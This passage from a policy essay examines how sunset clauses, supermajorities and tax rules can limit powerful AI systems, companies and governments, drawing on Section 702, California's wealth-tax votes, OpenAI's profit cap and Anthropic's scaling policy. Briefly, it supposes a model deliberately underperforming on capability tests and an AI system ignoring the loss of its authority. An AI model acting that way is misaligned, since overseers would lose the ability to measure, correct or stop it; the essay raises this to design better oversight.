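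Since 1977, most Texas state agencies have had an expiry date, usually every 12 years. A commission reviews each agency before its date, and the agency is abolished unless the legislature votes to continue it. The legislature has abolished around 90 agencies this way, though more than half of them passed their work to another body. Most agencies survive, but the bill that continues an agency often changes how it operates.

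### Section 702

Expiry dates on laws have a mixed record, as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows. The section lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In spring 2026 the House rejected both an 18-month and a five-year extension, according to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). After short extensions, Section 702 expired on 12 June, its first lapse in 18 years.

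The surveillance continued because a transition clause keeps existing court orders valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance court had reportedly issued a one-year approval in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told States Newsroom that Congress had planned for this situation.

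The renewals did change how the government used the power. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 renewal made the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches legally binding, but those procedures already existed, so the law can't explain the whole fall. Still, an agency that must keep asking Congress to renew a power has a reason to use it more carefully.

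### How often to review

Texas can wait 12 years because an agency's work seldom changes beyond recognition in that time. AI systems can change much faster. If something multiplies by G each year, the longest interval that keeps its growth between reviews to a factor of m is

interval in years = ln m / ln G

Suppose the number of decisions that a government delegates to AI triples each year. Over a five-year term, it grows 243-fold (3⁵). If the number is to no more than double between reviews, the government needs a review about every seven and a half months.

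| Growth per year | Growth over a five-year term | Longest interval that keeps growth to a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3-fold | 14 years |
| 50% | 7.6-fold | 21 months |
| Tripling | 243-fold | 7.6 months |
| Tenfold | 100,000-fold | 3.6 months |

The interval between reviews includes the review itself. If a review takes six months, a system that triples each year grows by 73% while officials study it, and they must start the next review within seven weeks of the last decision. Congress is much slower than that. Seven months after the House rejected the longer extensions of Section 702, the two parties still hadn't agreed on its future.

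More frequent reviews may also be less careful. US presidents already renew 44 national emergencies a year, and the Project On Government Oversight describes this as routine. A legislature that reviewed 50 AI systems every seven and a half months would have to make 80 decisions a year.

Even if an agency's rivals grow as fast as it does, the power that legislators review at the sunset date is much larger than the one they approved. If rivals grow more slowly, the balance of power may shift before that date. An agency that starts with 5% of a country's compute and grows 50 percentage points a year faster than its rivals would hold 39% when a five-year authority came up for renewal.

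### When nobody can afford to let it lapse

Even a timely review achieves little if legislators can't afford to refuse renewal. Suppose shutting down an AI system that runs the tax office would be worth $10 billion, mainly because it would reduce the danger of abuse. Shutting it down costs $1 billion at first, while the old staff and software are still there, but the cost triples each year as people leave and other offices connect to the system. After a little over two years, the cost exceeds the benefit, and by the five-year review it has reached $243 billion. Whoever runs the system knows that the legislature won't let it lapse, so they have little reason to accept conditions.

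Section 702 shows some of this dependence. The government says more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, relies on it. Once the court's approval expires, agencies would generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so keeping them all would take almost 1,000 applications a day. Congress let the law lapse anyway, but this seems to be only weak evidence against the argument, because the transition clause meant that the lapse had almost no effect at first. The expiry of the court's approval in March 2027 will be a better test.

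Two British cases in *The Digital Gorilla* suggest why some systems are easier to stop than others. In 2020 the government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government replaced it with teachers' assessments. A welfare fraud system flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, but officials paused only parts of it, and its logic is still built into the administration. The grading algorithm was probably easier to stop partly because teachers could still assess their students, whereas welfare staff had come to rely on their system. The exam results also affected many families at once, which made the protest stronger.

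### Rules that lapse before they bite

Temporary rules on AI can expire before they have much effect. A rule that lasts two years and gives companies 18 months to prepare applies for only six months. Companies that expect it to lapse may wait instead of complying. Few people will fight for its renewal, since hardly anyone has come to depend on it.

The Brennan Center's list contains a similar contrast. Barack Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks in 2015, and presidents have renewed it since, most recently in March 2026. Joe Biden amended the measures under it through an executive order on safe AI in October 2023. Biden's order ended by a president's decision rather than an expiry date when Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, but the emergency remains in force.

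Dependence can therefore protect a safeguard too. If insurers and hospitals relied on the safety audits that a temporary AI law required, they would have a reason to defend the law. Legislators who want such a law to survive should make it apply early, even if only to a few companies at first.

### Repairs

An authority could expire on a set date or when the AI system it covers has doubled in scale, whichever comes first, so nobody would have to forecast the system's growth. If the date were two years away, the authority would last the full two years for a system growing by 20% a year, but only about seven and a half months for one that tripled each year. Choosing what to measure is difficult. A compute threshold becomes outdated as software improves, and an agency could split one system into two to stay below it. A capability test could catch a model that improved without growing, but the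 developer might choose easy tests, or the model might deliberately do badly. Measuring several things, such as the number of decisions, the money involved and the people affected, and letting any one of them trigger a review would be safer.

Another repair is to require a larger majority at each renewal, to offset the growing pressure to renew. In a chamber of 100, the first renewal might need 51 votes, the second 55, the third 60 and the fourth 67. The US Senate already needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* gives this as one reason Section 702 lapsed. But unless the rule were in the constitution, a simple majority could repeal it or create the same power under a new name. A small minority could also demand unrelated concessions in return for keeping the hospitals' systems running.

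Rising majorities therefore make sense only if the country can manage without the system. Before an agency delegates any essential task to AI, it should have to show that it can do the task another way. It should then have to show this again every year by switching the system off for a week. In the tax example, this might keep the cost of stopping near $1 billion, so legislators could still refuse renewal at the five-year review.

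A fallback is expensive, and it has to grow with the system. If an agency handles 10,000 claims a day with AI and 2,000 without it, the fallback covers the most urgent fifth. If the AI's workload triples, the same staff cover less than 7%. The law should then stop the agency from delegating more work to AI until it expands the fallback to match, even though this would slow useful automation.

*The Digital Gorilla* argues that AI has no legitimacy of its own, and that people lend it theirs when they delegate decisions to it. The paper calls for institutions that keep checking whether this is still justified, with audits and ways to contest decisions. An expiry date on an AI system's authority would force such a check. Each permission, such as the power to reject benefit claims, could lapse unless an independent body renewed it after an audit. This is more practical than a sunset clause for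 the whole system, because officials could take back one kind of decision and leave the rest in place. The software could enforce the expiry by blocking those decisions after that date.

### The case against expiry dates

Sunset clauses also end safeguards. When Section 702 expired, the restrictions on how the FBI could search the collected information expired along with the surveillance power. Six days before the lapse, two senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president issued one after March, the power might return without the restrictions Congress had attached.

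With a fixed date, lobbyists also know when to act. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore Section 702 before newly elected members arrive. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to do this through the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. More than 25 civil society groups have objected that this would avoid a proper debate.

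Texas legislators ended their 2017 regular session without renewing the board that licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick had held up the bill to force a special session on unrelated measures, and the governor called one. But a sunset date also gives reformers leverage. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

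These objections are a good reason to put expiry dates on powers and leave safeguards permanent. Legislators would have to write the two into separate laws so that, for example, the duty to keep records and submit to audits would continue after an AI system lost its authority. A legislature should be particularly reluctant to put an expiry date on a tax or an antitrust threshold that limits a dominant company, because the company could escape the limit just by preventing a renewal vote.

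### When an expiry date is enough

An ordinary expiry date is still useful while AI remains a tool, because staff can take over if an authority lapses. Reviews every two or three years would suit most systems, or sooner if a system doubles in scale. The main reform needed is to transfer the power to renew emergency powers from the president to Congress.

When agencies have automated only part of their work, the fallback for when a power expires matters more than the expiry date. People can still do the most essential work, but only if the law requires agencies to keep enough of them trained, and does so before the old departments close. Systems that triple in scale each year will need a review every seven or eight months. Legislators will need a specialist body to carry out these reviews, but should keep the final vote on the most dangerous powers.

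Under full automation, people may no longer be able to take over when an AI system's authority expires. A second AI system from an independent developer could, if it ran on separate hardware and took over often enough to prove that it worked. Without such a fallback, a vote against renewal would shut down much of the economy, and no legislature would choose that. A dominant company would face an expiry date only if it needed a licence to operate, and a government that controlled the legislature could renew its own powers. An expiry date would have no effect on an AI system that could ignore the loss of its authority, unless someone else could cut off its compute.

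## Who enforces a limit, and who can repeal it

A limit with a sound formula still fails if the people it would restrain get rid of it first. Between 2025 and 2026, California's billionaires campaigned against a limit, OpenAI's investors made removing one a condition of their investment, and Anthropic rewrote one it had written itself.

### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of every Californian worth more than $1 billion. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion from about 200 people, mostly for healthcare. Voters rejected it on 3 November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million to the opposing campaign (ABC News, 2026, *California voters reject measure to tax the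 wealth of billionaires*).

The $378 million was less than 0.4% of the tax at stake. If the campaign lowered the chance of the tax passing by one percentage point, it was worth $1 billion to those who would have paid. By the union's figures, the average billionaire would have owed $500 million, while the proceeds came to roughly $2,500 per Californian.

Fast growth makes such campaigns even easier to afford. Supporters of the tax put Brin's fortune at nearly $300 billion. A fortune that size gains $100 million in two and a half days if it grows 5% a year, and in about seven hours if it grows 50%.

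The opponents also argued in the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, that a one-time tax could not pay for permanent needs, that the Legislature could extend it to other people without a public vote, and that departing billionaires would cost the state $25 billion. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* gives the same figure as a net loss, because the billionaires who left would no longer pay income tax there. The state's Legislative Analyst expected a much smaller loss. The summary published by the California Secretary of State estimates that the tax would have raised tens of billions of dollars and might have reduced income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. At that rate, the losses would take decades to cancel out the revenue from the tax. But the worry about departures had some basis, since Brin and his co-founder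 Larry Page had already started cutting ties with the state.

The tax would have been a weak limit on power anyway, because a fast-growing fortune recovers from a one-time levy within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg had also made a deal with his company, Meta, that would have helped him pay without losing his ownership stake.

### The ban that passed

Proposition 42 matters more in the long run. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires spent $159 million on it. The Associated Press called the result on 13 November, when the measure led by 2.6 points with an estimated 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026).

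The measure amends California's constitution to prohibit new state taxes on personal property, which means everything people own except real estate. The Secretary of State's official summary, *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, lists business interests, intellectual property and financial assets. The ban therefore covers the annual tax on large holdings that could restrain a fast-growing fortune. It presumably also covers a new state tax on owning AI chips, because business equipment counts as personal property. Taxes on income and land remain possible, and the ban doesn't bind the federal government.

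The amendment also prohibits new taxes based on a person's status before the tax takes effect, which would give owners time to leave. If voters had passed both measures, Proposition 42 could still have voided the billionaire tax by winning more votes, so the billionaires who paid for it had a second way to defeat the tax.

The campaign for the ban talked mostly about ordinary people's savings. Its supporters wrote in the California Secretary of State's guide that roughly 80% of Californians have retirement funds or savings, which the state could tax after already taxing the income. The union replied that the measure was a trick to protect about 200 billionaires. Both descriptions are partly true. The text does protect everyone's savings, which is probably why a measure funded by billionaires could win a majority.

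It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association and the state's Planned Parenthood affiliates also opposed the tax. In the same year, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for high incomes, and Californians extended a tax increase on incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The Washington and Colorado campaigns were far cheaper. Voters may prefer taxing income to taxing assets, or billionaires may fight asset taxes harder because they have more to lose from them.

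The union plans to try again in 2028 if the Legislature doesn't fund healthcare, but it would now also have to repeal the ban. Legislators can't override the ban, so even those who wanted a better-written wealth tax can no longer pass one.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything beyond that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI (2019)). The cap had no effect while OpenAI was small and would have applied only once it became enormously profitable.

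Later investors negotiated their own caps, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that new ones were in single digits. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. Such a cap would double about every four years, and an investment growing by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

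In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the caps altogether. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company in ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the investors' claims ended at about $272 billion, which Mowshowitz thinks was too low. The table still uses $272 billion, on the assumption that investors would have taken all profits up to that amount and none beyond it.

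| OpenAI's total profits | The nonprofit's share under the cap | The nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI has only moderate success, but far worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the outcome the cap was meant to address. Mowshowitz estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion.

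One remnant of the old idea is that the Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That would take average growth of 16.6% a year. At 50% a year, the price would rise tenfold in less than six years, but the Foundation would still have to wait until the fifteenth year for its shares. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the Foundation would get.

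### Why the cap went

Altman told employees that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions (OpenAI (2025)). He also wrote that the cap had made sense when a single effort seemed likely to dominate the field, but no longer did now that there were many strong companies. Fortune (2025) reports that he said more capital would also make mergers and acquisitions easier.

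Up to $20 billion of SoftBank's planned investment in OpenAI depended on the restructuring. Under the terms in SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second instalment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI reorganised its profit-sharing by about the end of 2025, and $10 billion if it didn't.

Altman's point about competition doesn't explain the cap's removal well. If competition were going to keep profits modest, the cap would never have taken effect and nobody would have needed to remove it. Investors may also have wanted ordinary shares because they are simpler and easier to sell, but some of them probably thought the cap might one day cost them a lot. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have refused a cap, but sees no reason why existing investors, who had already agreed to theirs, had to be released.

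Several bodies could have stopped the change. The nonprofit stood to lose most, but its board approved the terms unanimously, and nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated for almost a year before they let the plan proceed. They didn't save the cap, but they obtained real concessions on control: the nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its departure from its nonprofit origins. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, when, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the judge dismissed his claims because he had filed too late.

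The 2019 announcement had included the warning that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". The cap had a clear trigger and strong resistance, but it could last only as long as the board was willing to keep it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had set itself a different limit in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The limit was based on what a model could do and was triggered by a capability threshold.

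In February 2026 the company dropped this commitment. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's chief executive had recently argued, similarly, that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the revised policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy provides for risk reports, some with external review, and makes recommendations for the whole industry.

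The competitive argument has some force. If two companies with equal compute double it every six months and one pauses for six months, that company ends up with a third of their combined total. The pause might also achieve little, since the other company could build the same dangerous system. But the argument is weaker for a company that is ahead, and it supports a law that binds every company rather than no commitment.

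Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Whether or not they are right, Anthropic enforced the limit and was the only party that could amend it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Many of the revisions may be improvements, but a commitment that its maker can revise every few weeks is closer to a statement of current intentions than to a binding limit.

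### Why governments share power

Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies because more people have to agree. That protection depends on the government having reasons to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote mainly to avoid revolution.

Suppose the rich own 100 and expect democracy to cost them 30 in redistribution. If refusing means a 40% chance of a revolution that takes everything, they expect to lose 40 and do better to concede. If the chance is only 5%, they refuse. A promise of temporary relief wouldn't be enough, because the rich could withdraw it once the threat of revolution passed. The vote makes a promise of redistribution more credible by giving the poor lasting influence over policy.

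Automation could reverse this calculation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and that as AI replaces human participation, states could drift away from people's interests even if no AI system seizes power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the danger to the resource curse. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and one that relies on AI revenue might have even less.

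The table shows what happens to each form of dependence.

| Whom the state needs | What they can refuse today | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | To keep the economy running | Strikes still work in jobs AI can't do | Strikes cost the state almost nothing |
| Taxpayers | To earn and declare income | Wages fund less of the budget | A few owners of capital or AI fund nearly all of it |
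| Soldiers and police | To fire on a crowd | Fewer people control more force | Machines obey whoever controls them |
| Officials | To carry out an unlawful order | A small staff supervises AI systems | Orders go straight to software |

Unlike the others, the need for taxpayers remains but shifts to the owners, who gain the influence that ordinary taxpayers lose. If four companies paid equal shares of 60% of a country's taxes, any one of them could threaten 15% of the budget by leaving. Opponents of Proposition 40 in California already raised a similar concern when they warned that the state depended on rich residents for nearly half its income tax.

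The historical evidence supports part of the argument. Many oil-rich states are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but it doesn't show that they would survive full automation, because Norway still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the army. Retired people are another partial counterexample, since they keep their votes although the economy no longer needs their work. However, they have children and former colleagues whose work it does need.

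### Disruption and democracy by design

Trammell and Patel reply that people who produce nothing can still have power, because they can disrupt what others produce. They can block roads, cut cables or damage power stations, so owners may prefer to share some of their wealth.

How much they would share depends on what it costs to suppress protests as well as the damage protesters can do. If protesters could stop 1% of a $100 trillion economy for ten days, they would prevent about $27 billion of output. A government with no other way to stop them would be willing to pay up to that amount. But if automated guards could prevent the disruption for $1 billion, the protesters could extract no more than about that much. AI may increase both the damage a protester can do and the state's ability to prevent it, and nobody knows which will grow faster.

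Disruption is also a poor substitute for a strike as a basis for democracy. A strike's power grows roughly with the number of people who join it, but a hundred skilled saboteurs might do more damage than a million peaceful protesters. The saboteurs' leverage would also give the government a good excuse for surveillance, which would make ordinary opposition harder.

Trammell and Patel's other suggestion is more promising. A society could design its institutions to preserve democracy even if the government no longer needed its citizens. AI systems in the police and civil service could refuse unlawful orders and follow court rulings and election results. In one respect this could be safer than today's arrangements, since soldiers sometimes obey unlawful orders out of fear or loyalty, which would not influence a well-designed AI system.

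The weakness of democracy by design is that somebody has to maintain it. Amending a constitution usually takes months of public argument, while a few engineers might change an AI system's instructions in an afternoon without anyone outside noticing. The people who control the software could therefore repeal a constitutional limit without amending the constitution. So democracy by design needs the same outside approval and testing as the reset of government AI systems between presidents, and at least some machines that no single authority controls. It also has to be in place before the government stops depending on people, because afterwards people would have little to bargain with.

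### The June 2026 withdrawal

For now, governments have more power than AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order of the same month called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

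This is strong evidence against the idea that leading AI companies are already beyond control. Anthropic complied, and the government acted far faster than the competition authorities, which have spent more than six years on Google's search business. But it shows only that a state could restrain a company that still depended on that state's courts, banks and power grid. Under full automation, a company with its own energy supply and security might be less likely to comply.

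The withdrawal was also not an automatic limit. No published threshold required it, so other companies couldn't tell what would lead to the same treatment. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on its framework. Officials decided both to impose the withdrawal and to end it, so they could have spared a company they liked. Companies subject to that kind of discretion have a reason to please officials as well as to make safe models.

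Discretion is useful in an unforeseen emergency, when a fixed rule might not apply. As a check on dominance, though, it restrains a company only while the government wants it to, and it increases the government's own power instead of restraining it. Legislators could turn the same tool into an automatic limit by tying it to a published trigger, such as a company's share of national compute, and letting a court order officials to act if they refused.

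### Making repeal harder

No legal protection can bind an actor that already controls the courts and the army. The following measures can keep a limit in place until someone gains that control, and make it less likely that anyone will.

1. Require more than one vote to remove it. Suppose a limit's opponents have a 20% chance of winning a majority for repeal at each of five elections over ten years. If one win is enough, they have a 67% chance of succeeding within that time. If they must win twice running, as with Sweden's rule that two parliaments approve a constitutional change with an election in between, the chance falls to 13%. But if money raises their chance at each election to 50%, they succeed 97% of the time under the first rule and 59% under the second. Proposition 42 has only part of this protection, since a simple majority of voters could still undo it.

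2. Adopt the limit before anyone reaches it. A company that starts with 2% of a country's compute takes 50 years to reach 20% with a growth advantage of 5% a year, but only five years with an advantage of 50%. Until it gets close, a ceiling of 20% costs it nothing, so it has less reason to fight. Early adoption isn't enough on its own, however. OpenAI's cap also cost nobody anything at first, and the company removed it when investors began to care.

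3. Deny the benefit of repeal to whoever is pushing for it. South Korea's constitution does this for presidents, since a longer term can't apply to the incumbent. A law on company size could say that any relaxation applies only to companies below the old ceiling, or only after ten years. The largest company would then have much less to gain from lobbying, provided that the clause itself was equally hard to repeal.

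4. Give many people something to lose. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, so cutting it is unpopular. Even so, politicians have paid less than the statutory formula since 2016, while the fund's principal, which the state constitution protects, has remained. Popularity and legal protection work best together. A tax that paid every citizen each year, ideally in shares, would have more defenders than one that made a single payment to the health budget.

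5. Make the enforcers independent and give them their own AI. If a company's compute doubles every six months and its regulator's budget grows by 5% a year, the regulator's relative capacity falls by about 98% in three years. A rule could instead require each large company to fund a fixed amount of independent compute for every unit it controls. The regulator shouldn't rely on a model from a company it oversees, and members whom different institutions appoint for long terms would be harder to capture. Citizens and competitors should be able to sue if it fails to act, because a captured enforcer can end a limit simply by doing nothing.

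6. Entrench the purpose and leave the details easier to change. A constitution could permanently set a tax threshold of $1 billion, but if average wealth grew by 30% a year, that would be like a threshold of $73 million after ten years. A threshold expressed as a share of national wealth would keep its meaning. Regulators also need room to replace a measure, such as compute, that no longer tracks power. The slow route to repeal should stay open, because legislators may protect the wrong rule. Opponents of wealth taxes would say that Proposition 42 protects people's savings from bad policy, and if they turn out to be wrong, Californians will need a way to reverse it.

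## Limits in one country when capital and rivals are abroad

A national limit on a company's power can fail even if it is never repealed. The company can move its capital to a country without the limit, or a foreign rival that was never subject to the limit can overtake the company and become the dominant actor.

### How capital leaves

Trammell and Patel explain that most equipment wears out within a decade or two, so owners can escape a tax by building the replacements abroad, and they rarely ship existing factories. Suppose an investor has $100 billion of capital in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but puts all new investment into the other country. When the capital there reaches $200 billion, that country has twice as much as the one that raised its tax, and the investor's total has grown by half, to $300 billion.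 Trammell and Patel estimate that this takes around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and at most a year if it earns 100%.

The table gives more exact times. The last column is for equipment that loses 30% of its value each year, a rate they cite for the processors that run AI. The stock of equipment in the high-tax country then shrinks as the owner replaces it abroad.

| Annual return after depreciation | Equipment that doesn't wear out | Equipment that loses 30% a year |
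|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 9 months |
| 50% | 1 year | 6 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

AI hardware could therefore relocate quickly even at today's returns. Much capital stays where it is because it needs people, especially those with the right skills, and few low-tax countries have enough of them. Under full automation, robot factories could go to places with hardly any inhabitants. Trammell and Patel add that some capital might end up in international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction.

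A tax on owners is harder to escape than a tax on machines. A country can tax its residents on everything they own anywhere in the world, if the tax office can find it. People also care more about where they live than about where their capital is. But a few hundred billionaires can leave if the bill is large enough, as Brin and Page had begun to do in California, and a company can move its headquarters.

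Other countries can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland needed American finance far more than the United States needed Swiss banks. A haven's economy stays small as long as output depends on population. If a haven could add robots instead of people, its economy might outgrow those of the countries that wanted to punish it.

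### The global minimum tax

Governments have already found one way to make moving less attractive. They negotiated a global minimum tax through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The tax aims to make multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. More than 60 countries and territories have introduced it, according to Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses*.

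If a group pays only 5% in one country, another government can collect the missing 10%. The low-tax country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. A haven that stays out therefore gives up revenue without saving its companies any tax.

This gives even low-tax countries a reason to join. Monaco has just introduced a 15% minimum for certain large multinationals, as Povey (2026) reports in *Large multinationals face new minimum tax in Monaco*. Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax next year, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax, in a report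 quoted by Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

The design works less well against a country large enough to threaten the others. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, and his administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-ups, as the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* recounts. A year later, more than 140 countries agreed to a compromise that exempts groups with a US parent from the two backstop taxes, which other countries collect when the low-tax country doesn't. The exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

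American companies still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries that have them. Elsewhere they face only the US minimum tax on foreign profits, which is weaker, as Milin and Georges explain in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*. Its rate is 12.6% to 14%, applied to a company's combined foreign profits. In their example, a company earns $100 in a country with a 20% tax and $100 in a country with no tax. The global rules would add $15 of tax on the untaxed profit. A 15% minimum on the combined $200 would add only $10, because the high tax in the first country partly offsets the lack of tax in the second. Havens therefore remain useful to American companies, which include most of the leading AI developers. Governments are due to review the arrangement by 2029.

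The evidence on relocation is encouraging but thin. OECD (2026) compared companies just above the revenue threshold with companies just below it. Those above it paid higher tax rates but showed no statistically significant fall in investment or employment in the first year. Owners mostly move by redirecting new investment, so a large effect would take years to appear at ordinary returns. Companies near the threshold may also behave differently from the largest ones. The tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, before the American exemption. That is well below the OECD's earlier long-run forecasts, and Michel (2026) argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* that the costs are strikingly large for so little revenue.

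The minimum tax makes it easier for a country to keep a limit, but it is hardly a limit itself. Suppose capital earns 50% a year before tax. Its owner keeps 30% in a country that taxes profits at 40% and the full 50% in a country with no tax, so moving raises the owner's annual return by 20 points. A 15% minimum tax lowers the return in the second country to 42.5%, which reduces the gain from moving to 12.5 points. A company that reinvests so heavily that it reports no profit may owe nothing anywhere.

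### A higher rate for the largest groups

The Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the economic gains from AI, proposes building on these rules in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. The minimum rate would rise for the largest and most profitable multinationals, perhaps to 25%. They would then pay more than ordinary companies, since the average statutory rate in OECD countries is about 20%. Each country would still set its own rates for smaller businesses.

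The proposal would also change where companies pay tax. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, which provides less than half its revenue. A separate OECD plan, which has stalled, would let the countries where a company's customers live tax a quarter of its profits above a 10% margin. The Windfall Trust suggests raising that fraction to as much as half. A company with $1 trillion of revenue and $400 billion of profit would have $300 billion above the margin. If the fraction were half, a country with 10% of the company's sales could tax $15 billion of that profit, compared with $7.5 billion under the stalled plan.

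The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% minimum tax might raise at least $400 billion a year. But the tax needs American participation, and US groups are exempt even from the present backstops. It also needs rules that treat a company and its offshoots as one group, or the largest companies would split up on paper. The proposal acknowledges that tax experts will be deeply sceptical, and presents the tax as a long-term strategy that a recession or crisis caused by AI might make politically possible.

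That view of tax diplomacy is realistic, but waiting for a crisis would be harmful if the leading company was growing by 50% a year. Negotiations already under way might be quicker. The Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2026* says that countries are due to agree the final text of a United Nations tax convention in about eight months. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments have asked the OECD to plan further work on digital companies.

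Even if it succeeded, the tax would restrain the largest companies only moderately. On capital earning 50%, a 25% rate lowers the return by 12.5 percentage points, five more than the present minimum does. It would also slow all the largest companies by a similar amount, so it would do little to stop one of them from outgrowing the others. Its main value would be to let countries adopt stronger limits of their own with less fear of losing capital.

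### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A limit can also fail because a foreign economy grows faster, even if nobody moves abroad. Tom Davidson of Forethought gives two arguments that the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone.

One is that growth may speed up. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more workers, which produce more output and pay for more workers still. In his simplest model, without trade or copying, a country's output Y follows

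Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast.

If the leader's output is 50% above a follower's and both grow at 3% a year, the follower is about 14 years behind. If growth then speeds up until output doubles every two years, and the follower stays 14 years behind on the same path, the gap becomes seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

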